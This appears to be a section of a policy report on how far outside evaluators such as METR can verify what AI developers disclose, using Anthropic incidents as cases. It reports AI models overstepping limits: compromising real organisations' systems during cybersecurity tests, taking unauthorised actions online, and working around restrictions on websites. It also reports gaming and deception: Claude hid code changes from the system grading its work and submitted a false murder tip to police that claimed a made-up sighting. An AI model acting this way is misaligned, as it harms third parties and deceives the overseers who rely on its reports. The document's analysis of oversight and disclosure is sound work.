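| METR's work on Anthropic | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text | What Anthropic redacted |
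|---|---|---|---|
| Test of Opus 5.5, September | The model, through the API, for 10 business days | Could review and edit the summary | Not stated |
| Review of misalignment risk, October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact | Nothing |
| Study of research speed, November | Internal data, scores of unreleased models and interviews with staff | Could redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence |

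Better access won't solve every problem. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can clearly confirm or refute. An outsider can easily check whether o3 scores 25% on a fixed set of problems, but nobody has a settled method for checking whether the risk of losing control of a model is "low".

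### What only the developer can report

Some facts reach the public only if the developer reports them. An outside tester may be able to show that a model has memorised a particular book, but can't work out the full list of training sources by asking it questions. Outsiders also rarely see what happens during training, so buyers depend on developers to disclose problems that arise there. In the hub's Sonnet 5.5 entry, Anthropic discloses that it had seen Claude hide code changes from the system grading its work. When Anthropic later asked Sonnet 5.5 to summarise such sessions, the model mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time.

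Outside tests can also miss a failure inside the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in a risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping people make biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on the model. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the vendors that hired them could not have screened out a dangerous person. Anyone testing the public product during those 11 months could have found the filters working and reasonably concluded that Anthropic had them in place.

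Like OpenAI, Anthropic was slow to learn about some of its own failures. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its cybersecurity tests and found that three Claude models had compromised systems belonging to three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Using an outside tester can create risks as well as reveal them. Irregular, an outside firm, had run those tests with Anthropic, and a misunderstanding between the two left the test environment connected to the internet.

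In July Anthropic dated the earliest of these incidents to April. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) then added a fourth, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and which Anthropic's first search had missed. Staff found the missing records in August while collecting files for METR, so the outside review helped uncover the incident before METR had read anything.

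Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and the company found no other cases as serious. The search was thorough, but Claude could still have missed a case.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July the company stressed that no model had deliberately tried to escape its test environment. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, it later blamed its own security and two alignment problems, one of which was a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The UK AI Security Institute had meanwhile reported an incident from its own testing, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute found no resulting harm. Outsiders can report what happens in their own tests but depend on the company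 for everything else.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task, which the company calls "persistence". *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in the tip form and indicated that it might have information.

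Anthropic had told Claude not to log in to accounts, create them, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. It had not explicitly forbidden submitting forms, according to Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek news report. The incident therefore partly reflects a gap in the instructions. But Claude also falsely claimed to remember seeing someone near the scene, which no reasonable reading of the task required.

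| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| September 28 | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| October 9 | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 days and took another 11 to report it. A stricter reporting deadline could have shortened only those last 11 days. Finding the tip sooner would have required better monitoring of the company's own tests.

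The police had the tip in their records all along, but their system had marked it as spam, and Claude had left the name and contact fields blank. The police didn't know that an AI model had written it until Anthropic told them. A buyer couldn't have learned of the incident from the transparency hub either, since Anthropic dated its model report October 2, a week before it made the incident public.

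Many of the other cases involved federal, state and local government websites. In two, Claude obtained public data without paying the usual fee. Geo News says Anthropic notified the agencies but did not name them publicly, so outsiders can't ask them for their accounts of what happened. Anthropic stopped the testing process behind the false tip, said it was changing its training, and promised to report new incidents as it finds them.

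### Why published cases are a poor sample

Counting these cases would not show how often developers tell the truth. Companies largely decide who gets deep access, as Mother Jones points out, and they often influence what the evaluators publish. Suppose outsiders carry out 20 checks, and half contradict the developer. If nine of the 10 favourable reports appear but only four of the 10 unfavourable ones do, readers will see 13 reports and conclude that developers are right about 70% of the time.

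Outside checks also cover companies unevenly. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on AI models. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and had no company involvement. None covers a model from Google, Meta or xAI. This section discusses Anthropic's failures more than Google's partly because Anthropic let METR examine more of its work and published more of what went wrong.

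Other pressures exaggerate disagreement. Journalists are more likely to write about a score that fell when outsiders tested it, as o3's did from 25% to 10%, than about one that an outsider repeated exactly. Researchers also tend to retest results that already look suspicious.

Incident reports have the same problem, because a company has to search for incidents before it can disclose them. Anthropic found its fourth cybersecurity incident only after someone noticed that the first search had missed some records. A developer that reports no incidents may have had none, or may have searched less carefully. A ministry comparing developers should ask each one how many records it searched, over what period, and who checked the results.
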